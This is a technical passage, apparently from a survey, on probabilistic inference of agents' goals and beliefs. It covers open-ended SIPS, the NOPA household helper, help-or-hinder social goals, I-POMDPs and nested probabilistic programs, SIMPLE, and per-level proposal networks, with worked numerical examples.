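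Part of the remaining mismatch may come from the prior. Using raw word frequencies as the prior gave a poor fit, and drawing more samples did not help. The fit improved when the researchers flattened the frequencies to make rare words more probable. People playing a word game seem to expect a wider range of words than they see in everyday text.

### Accuracy, and what happens with a weak proposer

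To be useful in practice, the algorithm has to find the right word quickly, whether or not its inferences resemble people's. Accuracy below is the average probability the algorithm gives the true word, including at early pauses when many words still fit. The fast planner uses breadth-first search and updates its plan after every second action. The thorough planner uses A* search, which follows an estimate of the distance to the goal, and updates after every action.

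| Method | Planner | Seconds per action | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | Fast | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Exact inference | Thorough | 37.95 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 particles | Fast | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 50 particles | Fast | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 20 particles | Thorough | 2.14 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| Proposer alone, 50 draws | None | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

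Increasing the number of particles from two to fifty barely improves average accuracy, but it makes the results far more consistent. With two particles, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a single run may give the true word high probability or none. A robot acting on one run would need more particles than the averages suggest. A better planner raises the average more than extra particles do.

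Open-ended SIPS is more accurate than exact inference with the same planner, even though it is meant to approximate exact inference. Its advantage must therefore come from approximation error. This is probably because exact inference spreads some probability over hundreds of words that the proposer rarely or never generates. A small set of particles leaves out most of those words, so their probability goes to the words that remain. This helps when the true word is among the proposals and hurts when it isn't, as with "chump". So when there are few particles, the proposer still biases the answer somewhat, even with importance weights.

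Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried worse proposers. One completes any word-like tower without using the agent's latest actions. On its own, with ten draws, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.07. Inverse planning with open-ended SIPS, using ten particles and the fast planner, more than doubled this to 0.156, about the same as exact inference. A proposer that starts from the most recent tower still did better, going from 0.139 to 0.184. With only two particles, the weak proposer reached 0.115, because inverse planning can only score the words that are proposed.

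Later work has replaced the n-gram with broader sources of guesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to distil a language model's knowledge into small, fast proposers. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), which appeared a few months after their paper, uses language models to add and remove candidate goals during a conversation. Two robotics papers, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) and *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), cite open-ended SIPS.

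### A helper that guesses the chore

NOPA has a neural proposer, and the helper acts on the system's inferences while the other agent, which Puig and colleagues call the main agent, is still working. They presented NOPA at a robotics conference in London in 2023, along with a test called Online Watch-And-Help. In an earlier version of the test, the helper watched a complete demonstration before helping with the same goal somewhere else. The online version has no demonstration, so the helper has to work out the goal during the task.

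A goal in this test is a list of objects and where they should end up, such as two plates, two forks and two wine glasses on the kitchen table. The main agent might be setting a table, loading the dishwasher, stocking the fridge, preparing a meal or getting snacks. Of the 661 distinct goals, loading the dishwasher and stocking the fridge account for 315 each, because the main agent may put away any mixture of three to seven objects drawn from four kinds. The helper can see the whole apartment and every action, but it is not told which kind of chore the main agent is doing.

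The goal proposal network takes as input the difference between the apartment's initial and current states, expressed as changes in the counts of 136 types of relation, such as an apple being in a cabinet. It outputs a distribution over goals. Puig and colleagues left the sequence of actions out of the input because the training episodes show the main agent working alone, and events unfold in a very different order once a helper joins.

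Inference then goes as follows:

1. The program draws 20 goals from the network.
2. For each one, a planner predicts what the main agent will do over the next 15 steps. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible courses of action and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each goal and its predicted plan form a particle.
3. When the main agent acts, the program checks whether that action appears in each particle's plan, and deletes the particles whose plans lack it.
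4. When no particles are left, or 15 steps have passed, the program draws 20 new goals from the network using the latest state.

Two particles can have the same goal and different plans, so the program can allow for more than one way of doing a chore. The planner also uses evidence that the network does not have access to. In one episode, the main agent was setting the kitchen table for three. By the second step it had only walked towards the dishwasher, but that ruled out goals involving nearby apples and salmon that were not in the dishwasher. At step 8 it picked up a fork, and the helper set off to fetch a plate. At step 10 the main agent headed for the kitchen table, which showed that the plate should go there.

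### Choosing what to help with

A helper that acts on its best guess can do harm, since somebody has to undo the mistakes. NOPA's helper therefore looks for a subgoal that is useful under many of the surviving goals. Each candidate subgoal, e, is a single relation, such as a plate being on the kitchen table. Its value is

V(e) = w_r × p(e) × max(L_M(e) − L_H(e), 0) − w_c × L_H(e) − w_m × D(e)

Here p(e) is the share of particles in which e appears, either along the predicted plan or in the final goal. L_M(e) is the number of steps the main agent would need to bring e about, and L_H(e) is the number the helper would need. D(e) is how much further e would take the apartment from its initial state. The first term is the expected saving, the second is the helper's effort, and the third discourages needless rearrangement. The three weights were 1, 1 and 5.

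L_M(e) comes from the predicted plans if e appears in one of them. If e appears only in final goals, the program sets L_M(e) to 100 steps. Suppose the helper could put a plate on the table in 20 steps, none of the predicted plans includes that placement, and moving a plate counts as one unit of change. The value is then 80 × p(e) − 25, which is 15 if half the particles need the plate there and −9 if a fifth do. Waiting has a value of zero, because a relation that already holds takes no steps and changes nothing, so the helper prefers waiting to fetching the plate when p(e) is below about 0.31.

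Two other behaviours follow from the formula. If the particles disagree about which table the main agent will use, the helper may hand over the plate, since plans for both tables include the main agent holding a plate. If the helper has picked up a fork that turns out to be unnecessary, it can gain value by putting the fork back, because this makes D(e) negative.

### Testing the network and the planner separately

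Puig and colleagues trained the network on 6,000 simulated episodes in five apartments, or on 300 for a version with little data. They tested the helper on 100 episodes in two apartments that the network had not seen. They measured speedup, which is the number of steps the main agent takes alone divided by the number it takes with the helper, minus 1. A speedup of 1 means the task takes half as many steps. A helper that was told the true goal reached 1.29, so the task took about 44 per cent of the steps it took the main agent alone.

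NOPA came closer to this ceiling than any other helper that was not given the goal. It beat a version that replaced the network with uniform random proposals. If those proposals are spread evenly over the 661 goals, 20 draws include the right one only about 3 per cent of the time, although a nearly correct goal can still lead the helper to fetch plates. NOPA also beat a version that kept the network but removed inverse planning. That version took much longer to form a reasonably accurate idea of the goal, and help is most useful at the start of a task.

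A simpler helper that acted on the network's single most probable goal did worse than NOPA. The gap widened when the network was trained on only 300 episodes, which cannot have covered even half of the possible goals. As in Block Words, checking the proposals against a planner mattered more when the proposals were poor. Putting unneeded objects back only marginally affected speed, but without this feature the helper made 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

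These results come from favourable conditions, because the main agent was controlled by the same built-in planner that NOPA used to predict it. People do not follow that planner, so Puig and colleagues also recruited ten participants to play the main agent in ten of the test episodes. The participants worked alone, with NOPA, with the helper that followed the network's best guess, or with one that pursued a random goal. The helpers ranked in the same order as before, and NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between human and simulated partners (p = 0.40).

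With ten episodes, a test like this would detect only a large difference, so it is weak evidence that NOPA works equally well with people. The participants also did not try NOPA without inverse planning. The best-guess helper they tried also lacked multiple goals and the subgoal formula, so the study does not show how much of the benefit to people came from the planner's checks.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reused the test with the same speedup formula and NOPA's helping planner. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained proposer with a general language model but still discarded unlikely hypotheses. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Puig, listed NOPA among systems limited to predefined intentions, a closed set of tasks and separate episodes.

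### Rejecting goals instead of weighting them

NOPA has no importance weights. A goal that the network suggests often starts with many particles, and the program never corrects for this. If r(g) is the chance that a sampled plan for goal g contains the actions that follow, then the average number of surviving particles for g is

20 × q(g) × r(g)

Each goal's share of the survivors is roughly proportional to q(g) × r(g). This is Bayes' rule with the network's probability replacing the prior and a pass-or-fail test replacing the action likelihood.

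NOPA's planner starts from the current state and tests a goal only on what happens next, while the network accounts for the past, so leaving q in doesn't quite use the same evidence twice. In open-ended SIPS, the planner scores a new goal on every action since the start, including those that prompted the proposal, so the program has to divide by q. If NOPA's q were the exact posterior when the goal was drawn, leaving it in would be correct, and dividing by it would discard everything learned up to then. Any error from leaving q in therefore depends on how far q is from that posterior.

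Suppose the network considers three goals, and the main agent then picks up another fork.

| | Table for two | Table for three | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Particles out of 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Chance that a plan includes the action | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average number of survivors | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Share of survivors | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Correct share if the goals had been equally probable | 25% | 50% | 25% |

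If 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 were the right probabilities before the fork, the surviving particles give the right answer. If the three goals were really equally probable, the particles understate the probability of the dishwasher by a factor of three. The helper might still act the same way. The probability that the main agent wants a plate on the table is 92 per cent according to the particles and 75 per cent if the goals were equally probable. Both are far above the break-even point of 0.31 in the earlier example, while the dishwasher stays below it. The network's probabilities also matter less as the main agent's actions reveal its goal, because eventually only one goal's plans keep passing.

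Weights matter more in a household with different habits. Someone who never uses the dishwasher could account for this in open-ended SIPS by changing the prior. NOPA has no separate prior to change, only the mixture of chores in its network's training data. In principle, it could use a new prior by adding weights, multiplying each particle by the ratio of the new prior to the old one.

NOPA can also become overconfident because of how it replaces particles. It proposes new ones only when every particle has failed or 15 steps have passed. If 19 of the 20 particles fail and the remaining one is wrong, everything in that particle's goal has a p(e) of 1, so the helper treats the wrong goal as certain. Open-ended SIPS adds new candidates after every action, so a wrong particle is soon weighed against alternatives.

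When all the particles fail, the new draw depends only on which objects have moved, so it ignores what the planner had inferred from watching the main agent walk around and can bring back goals that were just rejected. The moved objects also include those the helper moved. If the helper wrongly puts a plate on the coffee table, the network may propose that the main agent wants plates there.

The two methods also handle an agent's mistakes differently. When a person briefly walks the wrong way, which no sensible plan for their goal includes, NOPA may delete every particle with the true goal. It then depends on the network to propose that goal again. If the network gives the goal a probability of 0.3, at least one of the next 20 draws will almost certainly include it, but at 0.01 the chance is only 18 per cent. Under the Boltzmann rule, the same mistake lowers the goal's weight without removing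 it, and later actions can raise the weight again unless resampling has dropped the goal.

In return, NOPA does less planning. Over 15 actions, its goal inference needs 20 tree searches if at least one particle survives throughout, and at most about 300 if every action eliminates all the particles. Open-ended SIPS with 20 particles always considers 300 new proposals over the same period, and must score each distinct one against all the actions so far. Puig and colleagues did not test a version of NOPA with importance weights, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy NOPA loses without them.

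## Agents who infer each other's goals, and why the cost multiplies

The agents in Block Words and in NOPA's apartments had goals concerning only blocks, plates and forks, but people often act because of what somebody else wants. Suppose Alice is heading for either a flower or a tree, and Bob pushes a boulder out of the corridor to the flower and into the corridor to the tree. He is probably helping her if he thinks she wants the flower, and probably hindering her if he thinks she wants the tree.

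Say the push shortens Alice's route to the flower by two steps, lengthens her route to the tree by two, and costs Bob one step's effort. His only other option is to stand still, which costs nothing. A helpful Bob values each step Alice saves as if it were his own, and a hindering Bob values each step she loses in the same way. With β at 1, the Boltzmann rule gives these probabilities:

| Bob's aim | What Bob thinks Alice wants | Value of pushing | Probability that he pushes |
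|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Flower | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| Help | Tree | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0.05 |
| Hinder | Flower | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0.05 |
| Hinder | Tree | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |

The observer can interpret Bob's push only by considering what he thinks Alice wants. If all four rows are equally probable beforehand, the push leaves helping and hindering at 50 per cent each. But if Bob has just watched Alice walk towards the flower, the observer might be 90 per cent sure that he thinks she wants it. The push then raises the probability that he is helping from 50 to 85 per cent.

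### Rewards that depend on another agent's reward

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, defined a social goal as a reward that depends on someone else's reward. If Alice is agent i and Bob is agent j, Bob's reward for taking action A_j in state S is

R_j(S, A_j) = ρ × E[R_i(S, A_i)] − c(S, A_j)

Here E[R_i(S, A_i)] is the reward Bob expects Alice to get, according to his model of how she plans, and c is the cost of his own action. The number ρ sets how much he cares about her reward, and it is positive if he wants to help and negative if he wants to hinder. Any action that raises Alice's expected reward counts as helping, so the definition doesn't need to list helpful actions such as pushing her along, clearing her path or stepping aside.

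The researchers tested this on 20 adults with animations of a maze containing a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. A small agent wanted one of the two plants. A large agent, which could push both the boulder and the small agent, wanted either to reach a plant or to help or hinder the small agent. In one scenario, the large agent wandered over both plants, so its goal was unclear until it moved down and blocked the small agent's path. Participants judged 24 scenarios at four points each, for a total of 96 judgments per person.

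The inverse planning model's predictions correlated with people's judgments of the large agent at 0.83. A rival model, which used ten visual cues such as the distance between the agents, came close at 0.77, but the researchers had fitted its use of the cues directly to the participants' answers. The two models differed more when the researchers separated social goals from goals about plants. Inverse planning did best on the social goals, with correlations of 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering.

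*Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to agents who know that others have social goals too. In its Social MDPs, an agent's reward is the reward from its own physical goal plus a social term, minus the cost of acting. At level 0, the social term is zero. A level-1 agent can help or hinder, but assumes that the other agent has only a physical goal. A level-2 agent recognizes that the other agent may also have a social goal. For example, it can help someone whose aim is to help a third person.

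An earlier version of Social MDPs covered only helping and hindering. The extended version adds competition, coercion and exchange, where the right reward depends on what the other agent intends, such as whether a competitor is trying to help you or stop you. The agent therefore has to infer both the physical goal and the social goal of the other agent, and inferring either one requires the other agent's plan at the level below.

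### Beliefs about beliefs

In both of these models, every agent can see the whole world. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent that can't. The agent keeps a belief, which gives a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each observation. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced the interactive version, the I-POMDP, in which an agent is also uncertain about the other agent's beliefs and goal.

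These things together make up an interactive state. For two agents, Jha and colleagues define it one level at a time:

- Level 0: s
- Level 1: (s, b₀, θ)
- Level ℓ: (s, b_(ℓ−1), θ)

Here s is the state of the world, θ is the other agent's goal, and b₀ is the other agent's level-0 belief, which covers only the state of the world. The other agent's belief at the level below, b_(ℓ−1), is itself a distribution over interactive states.

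Suppose a key is in either a red box or a blue box. A level-0 Alice might be 80 per cent sure it is in the red one. A level-1 Bob assigns probabilities to combinations such as "the key is in the blue box, Alice is 80 per cent sure it is in the red box, and she wants the key". A level-2 Alice assigns probabilities to combinations that each contain a complete set of Bob's probabilities about her. Even with two boxes, the possibilities are infinite from level 1 upwards, because Alice's confidence could be any number between 0 and 1, so a program can consider only a limited selection of them.

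Under the definition above, I-POMDPs let agents reason about each other's reward functions, because θ is part of the interactive state and determines the other agent's reward. Tejwani and colleagues write that I-POMDPs do not allow this. Social MDPs add rewards that depend on the other agent's reward.

In an I-POMDP, inference and planning each require the other. When Alice opens the red box, Bob uses a model of how she plans to work out how probable that action was under each belief and goal she might have. If Bob walks to the blue box while Alice is watching, she may conclude that the key is there. To choose well, he has to predict what she would infer, which depends on her own model of how he plans. Each nested model is one level lower than the last, down to a level-0 agent who plans as if nobody else were there.

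### Counting the combinations

Suppose an observer considers ten hypotheses about Alice, each consisting of a goal and a belief. For each one, the observer considers ten hypotheses about how Alice sees Bob, and for each of those, ten about how she thinks Bob sees her. These three levels give 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 combinations. With only three hypotheses per level, there are 27. Going from ten hypotheses to three reduces the work by 70 per cent at one level and by 97 per cent over three levels, which is why Jha and colleagues train networks to propose hypotheses at every level.

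Adding agents also multiplies the number of combinations. If Alice is dealing with two other people and there are ten hypotheses about each, there are 100 pairs of hypotheses per level and a million combinations over three levels.

These figures assume that no result computed for one combination can be reused for another. They also count each combination as one unit of work, although planning for one may take a long search, and the observer may have to repeat the whole calculation after every action.

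The first assumption often fails when everyone can see everything. Bob's choice at a given level then depends on his goal and the visible state, so a program can solve that problem once and reuse the answer. With ten plans at each of three levels, it evaluates 30 plans instead of 1,000. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reports that planning time for its fully observable model, the nested MDP, grows linearly with the depth of reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014) achieved the same kind of saving for probabilistic programs by storing and reusing intermediate results. Chen and Chang (2019) contrast this approach with a sampling method whose running time grows exponentially with depth.

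Reuse is harder when agents have seen different things, because two histories that leave the world in the same state can leave Alice with different beliefs. *Interactive POMDP Lite* avoids this problem by letting the planning agent be uncertain about the world while predicting the other agent as if that agent could see everything. The full problem can then be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The approximation is good when the other agent's sensors are accurate. It is poor when someone opens the wrong box because they don't know where the key is, since the model assumes they can see it.

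### Sampling at every level

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, adapted particle filtering to nested beliefs. In their interactive particle filter, each of Bob's particles contains a state of the world and a model of Alice, and her belief in that model is another set of particles. When Bob acts and observes something, the filter updates each particle as follows:

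1. It solves Alice's planning problem for that particle and samples an action for her.
2. It samples the next state of the world and what Alice would observe there.
3. It updates Alice's belief by running the same filter one level down.
4. It weights the particle by how well it predicts Bob's own observation, and then resamples the set.

The filter avoids listing every possible belief, but the number of particles still multiplies with each level. Ten particles at each of three levels make 1,000 at the bottom. The filter also generates its particles by simulating what might happen next, without a learned guess about which goals or beliefs fit the other agent's behaviour.

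Nested probabilistic programs are more flexible. A probabilistic program is ordinary code that also makes random choices, and its language can infer which choices would explain an observation. To model Bob thinking about Alice, a programmer puts one such program inside another.

The inner inference has to stay separate from the outer one, as Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) show in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will choose. If the programmer puts both choices into a single inference and adds a reward for meeting, the program makes a meeting almost certain. With two equally likely bars and a reward of 10, it would put the chance at 99.995 per cent, when it is really 50 per cent, because it treats Ali's choice as something Zoe can control. A correct program first works out the probabilities for Ali's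 choice and then uses them to work out Zoe's. This step has to be repeated for every hypothesis about what Zoe believes.

In *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018) simulated a chase on a map of Bremen, Germany. A chaser with a 45-degree field of view looks for a runner crossing the city between two unknown places. The smartest chaser imagines a runner who is avoiding detection, and that runner imagines a naive chaser who heads for random destinations. A simpler chaser assumes that the runner is naive. They ran each combination of chaser and runner 50 times.

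| | Naive runner | Runner who avoids the chaser |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser who expects a naive runner | 98% caught | 36% caught |
| Chaser who expects an evasive runner | 98% caught | 56% caught |

The extra level helped against an evasive runner and did no harm against a naive one. With 50 games per cell, the gain from 36 to 56 per cent is only about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. The extra level also required a lot of computation. In tests of how to divide up the samples, each game took over 57,000 calls to a route planner, spread over 28 time steps. Seaman and colleagues kept the total fixed and varied how many runners the program simulated for each of the chaser's plans. Simulating more runners per plan generally produced fewer extreme weights, but the estimates became less robust when very few plans were left.

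### Why a few inner samples can mislead

If a program saves computation by running only a few inner simulations, it can get the wrong answer however many outer simulations it averages over. Suppose Bob will guard the left-hand door if he thinks Alice is more likely than not to use it. She uses it 40 per cent of the time, so he should never guard it. But if an observer simulates Bob many times, and each simulated Bob estimates Alice's behaviour from a few samples, some of them will overestimate how often she uses the door and guard it.

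| Samples of Alice per simulated Bob | How often the simulated Bob guards the left-hand door |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |
| Correct answer | 0% |

A million simulated Bobs with three samples each would give a precise estimate of 35 per cent. The errors don't cancel because Bob's decision isn't proportional to his estimate. If he overestimates the 40 per cent slightly, he may switch doors, but if he underestimates it, nothing changes. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in general, when the outer calculation uses the inner average in a nonlinear way, as it does here, the number of inner samples has to grow along with the number of outer ones for the estimate to converge to the correct answer.

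Seaman and colleagues point out that their method does not have this bias. If R is the chaser's reward against one imagined runner, the usual calculation averages R over the runners and then takes the exponential. Theirs takes the exponential of each R first and then averages, and this average is unbiased for any number of runners. But the two calculations estimate different quantities, and theirs assumes a chaser who likes to take risks. Suppose each time step with the runner in view counts as one unit of reward, and compare a plan that is sure to keep the runner in view for two steps with one that has an even chance of none or four. Both plans average two steps, so the usual calculation gives each a weight of e², or 7.4. Averaging the exponentials gives the sure plan 7.4 and the gamble 27.8.

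Exact calculation avoids sampling error. Memo, the language that Chandra and colleagues use for the example of Zoe and Ali, calculates exactly when the choices are discrete. The course page *Generative Models 1* explains that Memo calculates probabilities directly instead of simulating them. Memo can also express an I-POMDP, and its developers provide one for an investment game. Its array operations make each combination take less time but don't reduce the number of combinations. A graphics processor can easily handle a thousand combinations. But with three levels and 800 possible goals at each, the number of goals in the hardest Block Words scenarios, there would be 512 million combinations before counting beliefs.

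Chandra and colleagues note that solving an I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, and that computing the best behaviour is often intractable. They do not present memo as a way round this difficulty, and they recommend choosing a simpler model where the situation allows it.

### Two agents in a physical world

*PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SIMPLE (SIMulation, Planning and Local Estimation), a method for inferring the goals of two agents and their relationship from a short animation. The agents are simple shapes that move around walls, carry objects and get in each other's way, and a physics engine computes the collisions. Each agent has a limited field of view. It may want to reach a landmark, take an object to one, or approach or avoid the other agent. It may also want to help or hinder the other agent.

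The reward for agent i, leaving out the cost of acting, is

(1 − |α|) × R(s, g_i) + α × R(s, g_j)

where α is 1 for helping, −1 for hindering and 0 for an agent that pursues its own goal. An agent that helps or hinders has no other aim. The researchers also assume that the agents know each other's goals, so neither has to infer what the other wants. They chose this over an I-POMDP to keep the computation manageable. SIMPLE's hypotheses therefore multiply across agents but not across levels. With 14 physical goals and four levels of strength for each agent, there are about 4,000 distinct hypotheses.

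SIMPLE examines only a few of them. It keeps 15 particles, each with a goal, a value of α and a strength for both agents, and revises them over six rounds:

1. It proposes goals that an agent ended up close to or made progress towards, and picks the values of α at random. A small neural network, trained on the agents' speeds and accelerations, estimates their strengths.
2. It simulates the whole animation for each particle and compares the result with what happened.
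3. It picks a stretch of ten time steps, favouring those where the simulation went most wrong, and proposes a new hypothesis from the movements in that stretch alone.
4. It simulates the new hypothesis and decides whether to keep it, using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard procedure for accepting or rejecting replacements.

Starting from a short stretch helps because the most informative moment may be brief. For example, once one agent is blocking another, the blocked agent's destination can be hard to infer, but its movements before they met may show it clearly. Six rounds total 105 simulations, including the initial ones.

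SIMPLE models each agent's beliefs by working out what the agent could have seen or touched so far and sampling possible worlds consistent with this. It does not guess the beliefs themselves, because searching over them as well would have been intractable.

On 100 test animations, SIMPLE was much more accurate than two neural networks that the researchers trained to name the goals and relationships directly.

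| | Correct goal | Correct relationship |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 99% |
| SIMPLE | 87% | 88% |
| SIMPLE, revising from the whole animation | 83.5% | 84% |
| SIMPLE, initial proposals only | 79.5% | 82% |
| Best neural network on each task | 48.5% | 77% |

The method reached most of its accuracy before any revision. The distance cue is crude, but it finds plausible goals, and simulation can then show which of them fit the observed behavior.

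SIMPLE's probabilities are less trustworthy than its best guesses. The standard Metropolis–Hastings rule divides by how readily the program proposes each hypothesis, for the same reason that importance weights divide by q. The acceptance formula in *PHASE* multiplies instead. Suppose the distance cue proposes goal A three times as often as goal B, and the simulations fit both equally well. With the cue held fixed, the standard rule would settle at 50 per cent for each goal, while *PHASE*'s rule would settle at 90 per cent for A. The multiplication may be a misprint, since the formula for the distance cue also has the wrong sign and would favour distant goals. But the same acceptance formula appears in the later paper on SIMPLE.

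*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SIMPLE with 200 new participants, who chose from a list of 36 goals. Individual participants correctly identified 78 per cent of the goals and 89 per cent of the relationships. The 97 per cent in the earlier study was the accuracy of the most common answer to each animation, which is usually higher than a typical individual's accuracy. SIMPLE did not differ significantly from people in identifying relationships, or in identifying goals in three of the four kinds of scenario.

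The exception was competition, as when two agents drag the same object towards different landmarks. SIMPLE identified 59 per cent of these goals and people identified 76 per cent. In one animation, an agent stole a blue circle to take it somewhere else, and SIMPLE inferred that the agent's main goal was to keep the circle away from the other agent's landmark. The two goals produce nearly the same movements while the agents struggle over the circle.

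SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with the distribution of people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The other models, including Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), all scored below 0.6. Agreement on the many goals that nobody would consider raises the correlation for goals. SIMPLE still falls short of the 0.92 correlation between two halves of the human sample on the same measure.

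The physics engine clearly helped SIMPLE infer goals. A version that only tracked facts such as "the agent is touching the circle" could usually detect when two agents were ignoring each other, but it identified just 35 per cent of the agents' goals. Without forces and sizes, this version couldn't determine whether an agent was strong enough to push an object where it seemed to be going. Ying and colleagues say the full model requires a lot of computation, and they plan to train a network to reproduce its inferences.

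### Putting the nested model inside a network

Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2019) had already moved nested reasoning into a neural network with *IPOMDP-Net*. It builds on *QMDP-Net* (2017), a network for a single agent that cannot see the whole world. QMDP-Net is recurrent, meaning it carries a set of numbers from one time step to the next. Its layers follow the steps of a planning algorithm. Some update an estimate of the agent's state, others compute the best action, and training adjusts them all together. IPOMDP-Net applies the same idea to an I-POMDP, so the updates to beliefs about another agent also happen in its hidden units.

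The network no longer needs a separate planner run for every combination of hypotheses. *SIPOMDPLite-Net* (2022) reduced the computation further by building in the simpler I-POMDP Lite model. It learned from expert demonstrations and outperformed the experts in some tasks.

These networks choose actions for an agent, whereas an observer wants to know what somebody else is trying to do. With an explicit model of Bob and the boulder, the observer can look up the probability that Bob thinks Alice wants the flower, and change it from 90 to 50 per cent to see how much the conclusion that he is helping depends on it. The observer can also check how probable the push was under each combination of aim and belief. IPOMDP-Net has no explicit table of these probabilities. Its structure suggests which units ought to hold the beliefs about the other agent, but it is trained on the actions it chooses,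 so the values of those units only have to lead to good actions and need not match a posterior over what Alice wants, or over what Bob thinks she wants.

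## A proposal network for each level of nested reasoning

To make nested reasoning faster, Jha and colleagues train recognition networks to propose hypotheses at each level, and use the nested model to score only those. They tested this on two simulated problems. In Construction, an observer watches Alice and Bob move blocks and has to infer whether Bob is helping or hindering Alice. In Driving, an observer predicts the next move of a driver at an intersection where nobody can see every car.

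### Training one level at a time

As in inference compilation, the networks learn from simulated agents, whose goals are known. But simulating agents who reason about each other is slow. Before each move, a level-1 driver has to infer where the other drivers are going, so the simulator has to run that inference at every step of every training episode.

Jha and colleagues therefore train from the bottom up, using each finished network to speed up the simulations that train the next one. Driving took three rounds:

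1. The program simulates level-0 drivers, who use exact inference to work out where the other cars are. A state network learns to do the same from what one driver has observed.
2. The program simulates level-0 drivers again, but now they use the state network instead of exact inference. A goal network learns to predict where a driver is heading.
3. The program simulates level-1 drivers, who use the trained networks to infer each other's goals. A second goal network learns to predict where these drivers are heading.

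Each level needs its own goal network because the same movement can suggest different goals at different levels. A level-0 driver who slows down may be about to turn, while a level-1 driver may slow down because she expects another driver to turn across her path. All levels share the state network, so adding a level requires only one more goal network.

This scheme could pass errors from lower levels to higher ones. If the level-1 goal network rarely proposed left turns, the simulated drivers in the third round would react badly to cars turning left, and the level-2 network would learn from those reactions. When the observer uses a network, importance weights can correct its skewed proposals, but they don't correct the episodes it was trained on. The experiments had only two levels of goal inference, so they provide little evidence about whether such errors would build up.

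### What a particle contains

Suppose Bob is driving and reasoning about Alice. Each of his particles contains a state of the world, Alice's belief and Alice's goal. The number of combinations is enormous, so the program works forward one time step at a time, drawing a state from the state network and a goal from the goal network. Both draws depend on what Bob has observed and on the particle's previous step.

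The program calculates Alice's belief instead of using a network to propose it. Once a particle specifies what Alice has seen and done, the model determines what she should believe. A network that proposed her belief would be hard to build, because it would have to output a distribution over all the probability distributions she might assign to the possible states.

Calculating her belief exactly is usually intractable, so the program represents it with a nested set of particles and updates the set after each of her observations, as in the interactive particle filter. The networks for each level supply the proposals for the sets at that level.

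### The weight, term by term

When Bob reasons about Alice, the importance weight of a particle is

w = (the sum over a_A of P(s | a_A, a_B) × π(a_A | b_A, θ_A)) / (q(s | o_B, a_B) × q(θ_A | o_B, a_B))

Here s is the sequence of states so far, a_A and a_B are the two agents' actions, o_B is what Bob has observed, b_A is Alice's beliefs along the way, and θ_A is her goal.

- P(s | a_A, a_B) is the probability that the world would have gone through these states, given what both agents did.
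- π(a_A | b_A, θ_A) is the action likelihood for Alice, which comes from a planner one level down.
- The sum covers everything Alice might have done, because Bob may not have seen all her actions. If he saw them all, only one term remains.
- The two q terms are the probabilities with which the networks proposed the state and the goal.

The belief has no q term because the program generates it with the same update that the model uses, so its probability cancels from the fraction. The formula also omits the prior over goals, which makes no difference if all the goals are equally probable. It omits the probability of Bob's observations too, so it is correct only if those observations are equally probable under every proposed state.

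Suppose Alice brakes at an intersection where a building blocks Bob's view of one road. Alice would be able to see a car approaching on that road, but Bob would not. Before she braked, the probability of a car there was 0.3. The state network now estimates it at 0.4, and the goal network assigns a probability of 0.5 each to Alice going forward and turning left.

| Car on the blocked road? | Alice's goal | Chance of being proposed | Probability of the state | Probability that she brakes | Weight | Posterior |
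|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Forward | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 24% |
| Yes | Left | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 27% |
| No | Forward | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 7% |
| No | Left | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 42% |

The posterior probability of another car is 51 per cent. Bob has used Alice's reaction to learn something about a road he can't see.

The weights also restore the dependence between the state and the goal, which the networks lose by drawing the two independently within a single time step. The probability that Alice is going forward is 47 per cent if there is another car, but only 14 per cent if there isn't, because without another car she is probably braking to turn left.

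The weights can't correct a poor approximation of Alice's belief, though. If none of the inner particles includes the car she has just seen, the planner computes π for a driver who doesn't know about it. As in the earlier example of the guarded door, adding particles for Bob doesn't help, and only more or better particles for Alice's belief would.

### Drawing new particles at every step

At every time step, Jha and colleagues discard all the particles, draw new ones from the networks, and score them on everything observed so far, instead of using a particle filter.

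This uses the better proposals that the networks make later in an episode. Suppose the goal network gives Alice's true goal a probability of 0.05 near the start and 0.4 near the end. Five draws would include the true goal 23 per cent of the time near the start and 92 per cent of the time near the end. A basic particle filter could use only the early draws.

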